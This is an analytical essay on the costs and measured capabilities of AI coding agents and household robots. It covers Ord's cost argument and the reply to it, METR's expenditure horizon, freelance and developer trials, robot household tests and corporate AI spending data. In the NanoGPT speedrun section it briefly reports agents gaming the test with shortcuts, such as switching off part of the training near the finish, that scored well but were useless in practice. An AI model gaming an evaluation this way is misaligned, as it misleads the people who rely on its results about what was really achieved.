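A longer horizon is of little use to an employer if the agent costs more than the person it replaces. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that this might be happening. Over seven years, AI models had grown about 4,000-fold in parameters, and the tokens they generated per task had grown about 100,000-fold. If costs grew faster than horizons, the METR trend would show what was possible but not what was practical, as Formula 1 does for cars.

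METR's total spending on a model is a poor guide to the minimum needed, because METR runs each model until further spending stops helping, and sometimes well past that point. Ord instead used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which plots each model's time horizon against the amount it may spend on a task. Dividing the spending by the horizon gives an hourly cost. On the chart's logarithmic axes, all points with the same hourly cost lie on one straight line, so Ord could draw these lines and see where each model's curve met them.

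Ord marked two points on each curve. The "sweet spot" is where the model's hourly cost is lowest. The "saturation point" is where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. The cheapest models, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, cost 40 cents an hour at their sweet spots, compared with $120 an hour for a human engineer.

| Worker | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost on tasks near its limit |
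|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |
| Human engineer | $120 | $120 |

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and expected practical use to fall further and further behind the METR trend. But Ord acknowledged serious limitations in this evidence. The chart covered few models, and METR seemed to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, an expensive older model. Correcting this could make the newer models' estimated costs several times lower. Ord also had not plotted hourly cost against release date.

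A later reply to Ord calculated cost ratios from METR's records of individual attempts instead of the chart. The cost ratio is the cost of the tokens used in an attempt divided by what a person would cost for the same task. For each model, the reply took the median ratio across successful attempts at tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% horizon. For recent leading models this median was roughly 3%, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

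The reply also tested what would happen if an employer capped spending at a set fraction of the human cost. It estimated the chance that an agent completes a task of a given length, and multiplied this by the chance that a successful attempt costs no more than the cap. The agent's affordable horizon is the longest task for which the product reaches 50%. This horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was unlimited or capped at 1/4, 1/8 or 1/32 of the human cost. At Ord's rate for an engineer, the tightest cap allows $3.75 for each hour the task would take a human.

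### Why the two estimates differ

Ord's method divides a spending limit by a time horizon, but the limit has to be high enough to pay for successes on tasks longer than that horizon. An agent with a horizon of 1.6 hours, for example, also succeeds on some four-hour tasks, and those successes shift the fitted curve to the right and lengthen the horizon.

Suppose an agent's successful attempts typically cost $2 for each hour of human work. A four-hour task then costs $8, and dividing $8 by the 1.6-hour horizon gives $5 an hour instead of $2. If the most expensive of the successful attempts at long tasks costs five times as much as a typical one, the limit has to be $40, and the calculated rate becomes $25 an hour. For real models, according to the reply, this method overstated the median hourly cost by between nine and 64 times. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of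 $1.29, but its horizon did not reach that range until the limit was above $10.

The spending limit would matter more if agents used all of it whenever they failed. In the same example, suppose half the 1.6-hour tasks succeed at $3.20 each and the other half fail after spending the full $40. Each success then costs $43.20 including the failure, or $27 an hour, which is close to the rate from Ord's method. The reply found that including failed attempts barely changed the median cost ratio for most models, though it raised the ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3. But an employer's total bill depends on the average cost, so a minority of failures that run up to the limit could add a lot to it without moving the median.

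The reply acknowledges another weakness: at any given length, agents may succeed mainly on the cheap tasks. Among successful attempts, the cost ratio falls as tasks get longer, probably because agents complete only the cheapest of the long ones. Looking at tasks on which agents usually succeed reduces this bias, and at the 80% horizon the ratio was still well below one. But nobody can know what the failed tasks would have cost to complete, and some might have failed at any level of spending.

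The human cost in the ratio is uncertain too. METR's contractors had to learn each task from scratch. If an employee who knew the code could do the same work three times as fast, a cost ratio of 3% would become 9%.

None of these corrections comes close to making inference as expensive as an engineer. Even if half of all attempts fail and a failure costs ten times as much as a success, inference comes to 33% of human pay per successful task. The reply's argument about the level of costs is therefore stronger than Ord's, at least for tasks within an agent's horizon. Its conclusion that cost adds no obstacle beyond capability is less convincing, because it counts only inference. In the earlier example of an hour's programming, paying the developer to check the output cost more than five times as much as the tokens.

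### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure, the *expenditure horizon*, that seems to contradict the 3% figure. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more with a smaller budget, and the person achieves more with a larger one. The budget covers running the agent, the person's time and the compute that either uses for experiments.

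The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, which used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. Most of the time had gone into ideas that did not work. At $150 an hour, each 1% gain would cost roughly $2,500, although METR considers the figure very uncertain.

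The agents started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 improved speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable but many were unoriginal. The agents also tried shortcuts, such as switching off part of the training just before the finish, which looked good in the test but would be useless in practice.

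An agent can have a cost ratio of 3% and an expenditure horizon of a few thousand dollars. For example, an agent might find a 1% improvement for $75 and then never find another, however much it spends. If a person would need $2,500 to match that improvement, the agent's cost ratio is 3%. Its expenditure horizon is $2,500, because a person with a larger budget would achieve more than 1%. If the agent had found the same improvement for $7.50, its cost ratio would be 0.3% but its horizon would still be $2,500, because in such a case the horizon measures how soon the agent runs out of good ideas rather than how cheaply it carries them out.

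The two measures also cover different work. Most of METR's time-horizon tasks have a definite end, and the 3% figure counts only those that the agent finished. The speedrun is open-ended, and by March 2026 people had spent hundreds of hours on it and made the easy improvements. Maintaining an ordinary company's software is probably closer to the time-horizon tasks in this respect, because few companies have optimised their code so thoroughly.

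METR's first test did not include the newer models Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. It also did not test people working with agents, which is how most engineers use them. A person who knows when to hand over a problem might do better than a person or an agent alone, though METR's earlier work found that people sometimes did worse with AI than without it.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects that someone has already paid a professional to complete. Each agent receives a project's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its result with the professional's. The agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good, so the index measures accepted results instead of partial progress.

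The best agent in the original test succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A client who used an agent for many projects would have to review 40 results for each one worth keeping at a 2.5% success rate, but only two or three at 41.3%. If each review took 15 minutes, checking would take 36 minutes per accepted project instead of ten hours.

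Conventional software engineering is only a small part of the index. Most of the projects involve design, architecture, video, animation or audio, and software appears mainly in the form of games, websites and interactive charts. The index is therefore better evidence for the broader claim that machines will do screen-based work before physical work than for the one about software engineers. Its projects also have a fixed brief, and the agent cannot ask the client questions or learn their preferences over several months.

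### Developers with and without AI

Tests of agents working alone cannot show how much time the agents save a developer who has to instruct them and check their work. METR tried to measure this with a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and even afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

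The trial no longer shows what current AI can do, because it used early models with time horizons of about an hour. It is still good evidence that checking and correcting an agent's work can take more time than the agent saves, and that developers' own estimates of the time saved are unreliable. The participants were also unusually hard to help, since they knew their code better than any model could.

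METR began a larger version of the trial with newer tools in August 2025. In the new data, included in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), developers from the original trial were about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster. Both confidence intervals included zero.

METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because the design had stopped working. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. If AI cuts the time for half of a developer's tasks by 60% but doesn't speed up the rest, and the developer submits only the rest, the trial will show no benefit. Developers who run several agents at once also find it hard to say how much time they spent on any one task.

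One way around the problem is to give everyone AI and vary the model. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, which means training an already trained model further. The pilot randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold gain. At $94 for an hour of a developer's time, saving 3.6 hours is worth about $340, so the newer model would have been the better choice even if its tokens had cost $300 more. The result applies to one task that a computer could score, and because everyone used AI, the pilot could not measure how long the same people would have taken without it.

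## Tests of robots on household tasks

Robot developers have no equivalent of METR's task suite. Most companies choose their own chores, run the tests themselves and decide which results to publish. Rivière and Denain brought much of this evidence together in a review published in February 2026. They defined six household tasks, looked for the robot that did each one best, and gave each task one of five grades.

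A task is at the *early research stage* if robots have shown only fragments of it, and has *significant limits in lab* if they have shown individual skills, but only under severe constraints. It is *validated in lab* if robots can do most of what it requires in controlled conditions with reasonable reliability. *Pilot deployment* means real use in a limited area or for a limited purpose, and *production deployment* means commercial use of proven economic value. No household task reached either deployment grade.

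| Task | Grade in February 2026 | Reliability | Speed compared with a person | Transfer to new homes or objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Towels about 5 times slower, jeans at least 10 times | 50 unfamiliar items in a new home |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails at the first try | Slow, with videos sped up as much as tenfold | New homes and new items |
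| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot does the whole task | Dishwasher about 40% slower for the best robot | Some wiping and putting away in new homes |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot does the whole task | About 10 times slower | Essentially untested |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | Spills water and pours it on leaves | Up to 2 times slower | None shown |
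| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Unclear | Sandwich 2.5 times slower | None shown |

The success rates for laundry come from Physical Intelligence, which was testing its own system. The grades also depend on how Rivière and Denain defined each task. Their cooking task requires a robot to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. No general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad, and in the best demonstrations of frying meat a person had already peeled and cut the ingredients. But a robot that could make only five dinners and couldn't learn more might still be worth having. The laundry task covers only folding, so it is easier than the whole chore, which also includes loading the washing machine, moving the wet clothes to the dryer and putting the folded ones away.

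### What has changed since February

The strongest new evidence concerns tidying. In September 2026 the US robot maker Figure tested its humanoid in 30 homes it had rented in the San Francisco Bay Area. A new model, Helix 2.5, controlled the robot as it tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robot completed 56% of trials with this model and 9% with a version that had not learned from Figure's dataset of human behaviour. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, gives the count as 237 successes in 420 trials and describes the evaluation as blind.

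In Figure's test, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys in a living room to pass and got no partial credit, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a report from Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技. A trial also counted as a failure if a person stepped in even once for safety. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes and checked that the toys, towels and bedding were not in the training data for the tasks. But the robot had practised all three tasks elsewhere, so the test measured whether it could do them in new homes with new objects, not whether it could take on a new chore.

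Scoring whole tasks makes a modest difference in skill look large. Suppose the robot tidied living rooms at its average rate of 56%, and each of 14 toys was a separate step with the same chance of success. It would then have put away about 96% of the toys, since 0.96 to the 14th power is about 0.56. The version that passed 9% of trials would have put away about 84%. To pass 90% of trials, roughly the rate at which Rivière and Denain expect a large consumer market to open up, the robot would need to put away 99.2% of the toys, making about a fifth as many mistakes.

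The 9% baseline is also weak, because it started from random settings and learned only from the data for the three tasks. The comparison therefore shows that training on human behaviour is much better than no general training, but not that Figure's dataset is better than the text and images from which most rival models start. Figure says the dataset is growing by 35 minutes of recorded human activity every second, or about 50,000 hours a day. At that rate it would reach Goldberg's estimate for large language and vision models in 48 years, compared with 1,700 at Generalist AI's pace.

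Speed remains a weakness. In Figure's videos, the robot took about a minute and a half to collect the toys in one room but more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Figure had shown faster work earlier in the year, in rooms it chose itself. In its *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two robots tidied a bedroom together in two minutes.

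The earlier example had a leased robot attempting 20 half-hour chores a week. At the 56% success rate, each hour it saved would cost about $41, a little less than a cleaning company charges. That figure uses the $499 monthly lease for 1X's NEO. Rivière and Denain put the price of Figure's robot at $130,000, and spreading that over three years would raise the cost to about $187 an hour.

The other grades have changed less. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model, from April 2026, can replace the bag in a trash can, which is part of what was missing from the trash task, but tying the bag and carrying it outside are separate problems. The company also tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, where it followed sequences of three to six instructions, such as putting things away and wiping up spills. This is better evidence of transfer to new kitchens than Rivière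 and Denain had, but it doesn't amount to cleaning a whole kitchen after a meal. In cooking, the model can peel vegetables and, with coaching, load an air fryer. The lowest grade still seems right for cooking, because a complete recipe requires much more than either of these.

### From π0.5 to π0.7

Physical Intelligence has published enough about its models to show where the improvement came from. All the results that follow are the company's own.

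Physical Intelligence designed its *π0.5* model (2025) to work in unfamiliar homes, and did not try to teach it new or more delicate skills. When told to clean a bedroom, the model first generates a short instruction, such as "pick up the pillow", and then generates the next second of movement as 50 small steps. Only about 400 hours of its training data came from mobile robots like those in the tests. The rest included recordings from fixed arms in many homes and from other kinds of robot, images and text from the web, and sessions in which a person talked a robot through a chore.

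To find out what each source contributed, the company left them out one at a time and retrained the model.

| Training data | Cleaning tasks in new homes | Moving unfamiliar objects into a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web images and text | 82% | 74% |
| Without other kinds of robot | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

The web data made almost no difference to cleaning but helped a great deal with objects the robot had never handled, presumably because the model's training data included pictures of them. Recordings from other robots helped with both. A company that wants to sell household robots can therefore gather much of its data on cheap fixed arms before putting mobile robots in homes.

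Performance also rose with the number of homes in the training data. After about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well as one that had trained in the test homes. This is encouraging for transfer, but it also means that unfamiliar surroundings caused few of the remaining failures, so training in more homes would not fix most of them. The company described the model as "far from perfect".

The 83% is an average that gives credit for completing parts of a task, such as the share of objects that end up in the right place, so it is not comparable to Figure's 56%, which counts only finished tasks. A robot with an 83% chance of putting away each object would put away all 14 toys in a room about 7% of the time.

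Later versions were more reliable and could do a wider range of tasks. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to train a separate model for each of three tasks: folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. In March 2026 it added a memory that lets a model carry out tasks lasting more than ten minutes. This matters in a kitchen, where a robot has to remember which cupboards it has already filled.

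Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a single general model, matched those specialists' success rates and sometimes worked faster. It learned partly from recordings of the specialists. The company also labelled its training data by speed and quality so that the model could learn from clumsy attempts without copying them.

In the company's most striking test, a robot had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. A search of the training data found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some related material from a public dataset. When simply told to do the task, the robot did part of it after several false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company then trained the system's planning part on those spoken instructions, and the robot could do the task without a coach. Nobody had to steer its arms at any point. If this works for other appliances,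 a household could teach a robot a new chore in the time it takes to explain it a few times.

The success rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. An early version worked 5% of the time, and half an hour of rewording raised that to 95%, a researcher told Business Ghana. A customer at home would not know which words to change. Sergey Levine, a co-founder, added that the model could not yet make toast from a single command, though it usually succeeded if someone talked it through each step.

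The model could also fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had no laundry data. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced remote operators who were also new to folding with those arms. More generally, the company said the model's success rate was often above 90% for tasks in the training data and 60 to 80% for new tasks, or familiar tasks on a new robot.

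In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened its newest models to outside developers. Its announcement, *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), describes how the company's partners got their robots to work. They recorded demonstrations, trained a model, tried it on the robot and used the failures to decide what to record next. One firm spent four days on this process to get a robot to smooth the rough edges of a single machine part. Four days is very short for industrial automation but far too long for a household.

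### Holson's challenges

A company that sets its own tests can avoid the tasks its robots do badly. Benjie Holson's household challenges are useful because an outsider chose them to be hard. In September 2025 Holson published 15 tasks in five groups, each with bronze, silver and gold levels. The tasks included going through a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out, using a key, and washing a greasy pan.

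Holson expected robots to manage some of the bronze tasks within a month or two and the hardest tasks after a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 tasks in about three months, according to Scientific American. The company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes the attempt. Most tasks required less than nine hours of new data, and the robots won gold in three groups and silver in the other two.

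"Completed" means that the robot did the task on video. Over repeated attempts, the robots succeeded 52% of the time on average and got 72% of the way through the task. As a control, the company took a model that had been trained on images and text, but not on general robot movement data, and gave it the same data for each task. It never succeeded and got 9% of the way through. The few hours of recording for each task were therefore enough only because the company had already paid for far more recordings of robot movement.

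Nine hours of demonstrations would cost about $200 if an operator earns $22 an hour. Holson estimates that each step towards working in any home multiplies the data needed by ten, so two steps would raise this cost to about $20,000 per task. That is small for a company with thousands of customers, though it leaves out engineers, robots and computing. The cost of labour for demonstrations does not seem to be what prevents robots from doing these chores.

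The robots' hands limited the results more than money did. The robots had no sense of touch, but they could judge force from wrist cameras, which showed the rubber fingers and the object bending. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a dress shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange, so the company missed the gold medals for those two tasks. Its robot did peel an orange with a metal tool, but this was against the rules.

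A different robot hand solved the second problem within months. In April 2026 the Chinese company Xingdong Era had a robot peel oranges with its bare fingers, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence had done with the tool, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). Xingdong Era also beat the earlier times for unlocking a lock and turning socks inside out, and needed 32% less data for the socks. The first results are less likely to have been a fluke now that a second company has reproduced them. Holson has since published a harder set of tasks.

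### Napkins and mixed laundry

Dyna Robotics tested its robot on a single easy item, a cloth napkin. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) reports that the robot worked for 24 hours without help, taking napkins from a stack, folding each one four times and putting it in a bin. It folded more than 850 napkins with a success rate of 99.4%.

Dyna put the speed at 60% of a person's, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 850 napkins in 24 hours. That total works out to one napkin every 102 seconds, which implies that a person would need about a minute per napkin. Most people could fold one much faster. Perhaps the 60% covers only the folding itself and excludes pauses and retries.

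Reaching that reliability took several rounds of practice. At first the robot needed frequent help. It then ran alone for eight hours, then for 24 hours at a low rate, and finally for more than 24 hours at a steady high rate, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). Another model scored its attempts, and the training deliberately included recovering from mistakes. Separating the napkins was especially difficult because the robot could pull two from the stack and had to detect this and put one back.

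The method also worked in paid work on towels, which are almost as simple to fold as napkins. Rivière and Denain report that Dyna's robot folded more than 200,000 towels in three months for ten commercial clients of a laundry, and 99% passed inspection. A single robot would have had to fold one every 39 seconds, day and night, so either it had become much faster since the napkin run or Dyna was using several.

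A family's laundry is harder than napkins. In a load of 20 T-shirts and shorts and ten items as awkward as jeans, a robot with Physical Intelligence's 2025 success rates of 95% for the first group and 75% for the second would fail on three or four items. At Dyna's rate, a robot handling 30 napkins per load would fail about once in every five or six loads. Physical Intelligence's model also ran Weave's laundry robot without human help 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), whereas Dyna's napkin run needed no human help.

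A laundry can make its robot more reliable by accepting only towels, because it has enough towels to keep the machine busy. A household has perhaps ten a week. Limiting a home robot to towels would raise p, the chance of success in the cost formula, but it would also lower N, the number of results that share the cost of the robot, and the second effect is likely to be much larger.

### Long chores

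A robot folding a basket of laundry can fail on one shirt and still fold the rest. Many other chores are a series of steps in which one failure spoils the whole result. If a chore has 20 steps and the robot has a 95% chance of success on each, it completes the chore 0.95^20, or 36%, of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, it needs about 99.5% per step.

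In January 2026, Figure's robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, using the control system described in the company's *Introducing Helix 02*. Figure counted 61 separate actions in the chain, according to Ngo (2026), *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*. If each action had a 99% chance of success and the robot could not correct mistakes, it would complete all 61 on 54% of attempts, and the company would need about two attempts on average to film a perfect run. At 95% per action, it would need about 23. Figure could film a perfect run at either success rate, so a single successful run is weak evidence of the robot's reliability.

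Recovery changes these figures a great deal. Let p be the chance that a step succeeds, and r the chance that the robot notices a failure and is still in a position to try again. With one retry, the chance of getting past the step is

p + (1 − p)rp.

The table uses r = 0.8, so the robot gets a second try after four failures in five.

| Success per step | 20 steps, no retries | 20 steps, one retry | 61 steps, no retries | 61 steps, one retry |
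|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 79% | 4% | 48% |
| 99% | 82% | 96% | 54% | 88% |
| 99.9% | 98% | over 99% | 94% | 99% |

On a 20-step chore, a robot that gets each step right 95% of the time and can retry does almost as well as one that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot. Retrying adds little work, since there is only about one failure per chore. Most of the chores that still fail do so because the robot missed a mistake or could not undo it. Better grasping would reduce mistakes, but a robot that drops a glass cannot try again, even if it notices. Mistakes therefore do more harm in cooking than in tidying, where a robot can pick up a dropped toy.

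Robots have begun to recover from simple mistakes. 智东西 noted that in one of Figure's videos, the robot failed to grasp the last toy, then changed its angle and tried again. Language models might help by supervising the system that moves the arms. Anthropic found that newer models are better at recognising when a proposed movement will fail. Supervision by the strongest models helped on tasks the movement system could not do alone, but even these models made performance slightly worse on tasks it could already do.

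A person can instead correct the robot's failures, but must be paid for the time. Suppose a 20-step chore takes ten minutes by hand, and a remote operator spends two minutes on each failure. If the robot succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it fails once per chore on average, so the operator works for 20% of the time the chore would take by hand. Esposito and Zhang assume the same share for reviewing AI-assisted work. With 99% success per step, the operator's share falls to 4%.

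The calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, but a robot's failures, like a coding agent's, probably cluster. A robot that succeeds at 95% of steps on average may complete every step in most kitchens and fail repeatedly in one with unusual drawer handles. It would then complete more whole chores than the table indicates, but would be no use to the household with the unusual handles.

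### Comparisons on shared tasks

Independent tests give much lower success rates than the companies report. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, teams had a simulated robot attempt the same 50 household chores. The winning entry, which was built on π0.5, scored 26% on a measure that gives credit for partly finished chores.

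The original π0.5 scored 20.5% on MolmoSpaces, a public benchmark, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. That figure comes from Multiverse Computing, which was promoting a compressed version of the model that scored 30.8%. Physical Intelligence had reported 83% and 94% for π0.5 in its own tests.

These numbers may be compatible, because the tests differ. Physical Intelligence tested its model on its own robots, using the kinds of chore it had collected data for, and averaged the results over parts of tasks. A shared benchmark usually tests chores that the developer did not choose, often in a simulator, where errors in modelling physical contact can lower a good model's score. The companies' results are closer to what a robot can do after someone has prepared it for a job, and the benchmark results are closer to what it can do without that preparation. A household needs a robot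 that works on arrival, although the supplier could do some of the preparation before delivery.

Figure tested its robot in 30 real homes and counted only finished tasks, as a strict outside test would, but it picked the three tasks and trained the robot on them. Its 56% success rate is well above the outside results and well below the 95% that Physical Intelligence reported for folding T-shirts. Differences in scoring and preparation could account for much of that spread, even if the underlying models were the same.

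Shared tests are rare partly because they are expensive. Somebody has to scatter the toys again before each trial, and if setting up and running a trial takes ten minutes, Figure's 420 trials would have taken 70 hours. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* lists this resetting among the costs that testing a language model does not involve.

RoboArena reduces the cost of testing by sharing the work among volunteers, who run two models on the same task and judge which did better. The results are used to rate the models, much as chess players are rated. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* argues that this suits robotics because a tournament needs fewer trials and is harder to overfit. However, some teams that volunteered as judges often left assigned comparisons unfinished, which could distort the ratings if they tended to drop the comparisons their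 own models were losing. Even accurate ratings only rank the models against each other, so a model that finishes one chore in ten can come top if the others finish none.

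## Coding agents and household robots in paid use

Repeat purchases show that customers consider a machine's work worth the price, which no benchmark can establish. By the autumn of 2026, tens of thousands of American firms were paying for AI every month, and engineering teams accounted for most of the spending. Tau Robotics, which sends humanoid robots to clean homes in San Francisco, had by then completed a couple of hundred visits.

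### What firms spend on AI

Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, publishes a monthly index of AI spending by more than 70,000 businesses. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October the top 1% of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI, 625 times as much as the median firm in the whole sample. The table also uses Ramp's first per-employee figures, from *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, and the July figures, from PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI*.

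| AI spending per employee per month | Top 1% of firms | Top 10% | Median firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release, June 2026 | $7,449 | $611 | $11.38 |
| July 2026 | $7,400 | $650 | $11.95 |
| October 2026 | $10,200 | $801 | $16.32 |

Spending at the median firm grew by 43% over this period, faster than in the other two groups, but the increase was only $5. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, $16.32 would buy about three of the 100-step coding sessions described earlier.

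A survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, closely matches Ramp's data for ordinary firms. More than half of its respondents expected to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026, and Ramp's October median comes to $196 a year. But the survey's top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800 per employee, while Ramp's figure for the top tenth comes to about $9,600 a year. Part of the gap arises because $2,800 is the minimum for the survey's top tenth. Ramp's heaviest spenders are also mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services.

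In June, even the top 1% spent less than half an engineer's monthly salary per employee. By October, their monthly spending per employee had reached about 63% of the $16,300 that the median developer costs an employer. If engineers made up half the staff and did all the spending, it would come to $20,400 per engineer, which is more than the median developer costs.

Much of this money probably does not replace anyone's work. At the 3% cost ratio found in METR's records, $10,200 of inference per employee would complete tasks worth $340,000 in human pay, the monthly cost of about 21 developers. It is hard to believe that firms are getting that much, so some of the spending must go to failed attempts and to work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Ramp also defines AI spending broadly. According to TechInformed, it includes rented AI chips and tokens as well as subscriptions to language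 models and coding agents. A start-up that sells a chatbot could therefore rank among the heaviest spenders even if its engineers used no coding agents.

Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Their spending had fallen since the summer, even as they used AI more. The average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in October alone, while businesses' token spending rose by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. These figures imply that firms bought roughly 28% more tokens for about the same money. The amount of work that agents attempt can therefore grow quickly while spending stays flat.

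### Budgets and spending limits

*'AI-pilled' firms spend $7,500 per employee each month on AI* (Bellan, 2026) cites an Nvidia executive who says their team spends more on compute than on salaries, and the head of the start-up Mercor, who says the company spends more on tokens for its internal agents than on employees. Neither example shows that agents cost more than people for the same work. An AI research team, for example, needs a lot of compute for its experiments regardless of how many people it employs.

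Huxiu's *Ramp AI Index显示最积极采用AI的公司每月每位员工花费7500美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that several other firms used up a year's AI budget early or received token bills several times larger than expected. Managers who had encouraged staff to use as much AI as possible began to discuss spending limits. The article puts the average corporate AI budget at $7 million in 2026, up from $1.2 million in 2024. It puts the cost of one interaction with a well-organised system of agents at about $1.20, compared with 4 cents for a simple model workflow in 2023.

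A spending limit can make sense even if agents are much cheaper than people. Most firms cannot yet measure what their AI spending is worth, according to Huxiu. A manager who sees a bill triple but cannot see which tasks the money went to has little reason to approve the next increase. Firms can also save money by using cheaper models, without giving agents less work. Ramp found that firms were increasingly choosing such models, including some from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

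### AI's share of the code

Companies can measure AI's share of their code in several ways, and the results may differ greatly. Ramp counts pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before adding them to a product. Huxiu reports that 84% of Ramp's staff use coding agents every week, and that non-engineers submit 12% of the pull requests for its production code. These employees submit thousands of pull requests a month, using an agent that Ramp built.

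The 12% figure measures who directs the work, so AI's share of the code could be much higher. Agents presumably wrote most of the changes from non-engineers, and engineers use agents too.

An agent's share of changes can also differ from its share of lines. Suppose an agent makes nine changes of ten lines each, and an engineer makes one change of 910 lines. The agent has made 90% of the changes but written 9% of the lines. Counting lines can also overstate the agent's contribution, because it may write a long program where a short one would do, and a developer may rewrite much of what it produces.

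Neither count measures the labour saved. The surveyed Microsoft developers spent only about 11% of their week writing code, and some of the time saved on it may go into review. At Ramp, the more important change may be that some employees no longer have to ask an engineer for small improvements. This reduces the work of explaining and scheduling those requests, which no measure of code would include.

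### Automating the last part of software production

Some software engineers argue that automating the last part of software production would cost more than it saved, as automating the last part of a task often does in computer vision. In software, small errors build on one another. An agent may choose a slightly unsuitable design and then make ten changes that depend on it. If each change moved a program 5% further from what its owner wanted, and these deviations compounded, the program would be 28% off after five changes and 63% after ten.

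These percentages are only illustrative, but a simple model shows why some review can remain worthwhile. Suppose a developer's review costs R and corrects all the changes since the last one. The first change after a review costs nothing to correct, the second costs b, the third 2b, and so on, because later changes build on earlier mistakes. If the developer reviews the program after every n changes, the average cost per change is

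R/n + b(n − 1)/2,

which is lowest when n = √(2R/b).

If a review costs $20 and b is 40 cents, the developer should review every ten changes, at an average cost of $3.80 per change. Reviewing after every change, or only after every 100, would cost $20 per change. If a better agent cut b to 10 cents, the best interval would double to 20 changes and the average cost would fall to $1.95. Time spent reading each change would add the same amount per change at any interval, so it would not alter the best one. In this model, better agents need less review, but stopping review altogether never saves money while their errors still accumulate.

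Business spending in late 2026 fits this argument. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reasons that agents working around the clock would use tokens on weekends as well as weekdays. Instead, Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of corporate card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours, and finds no sign of "software factories" running without them.

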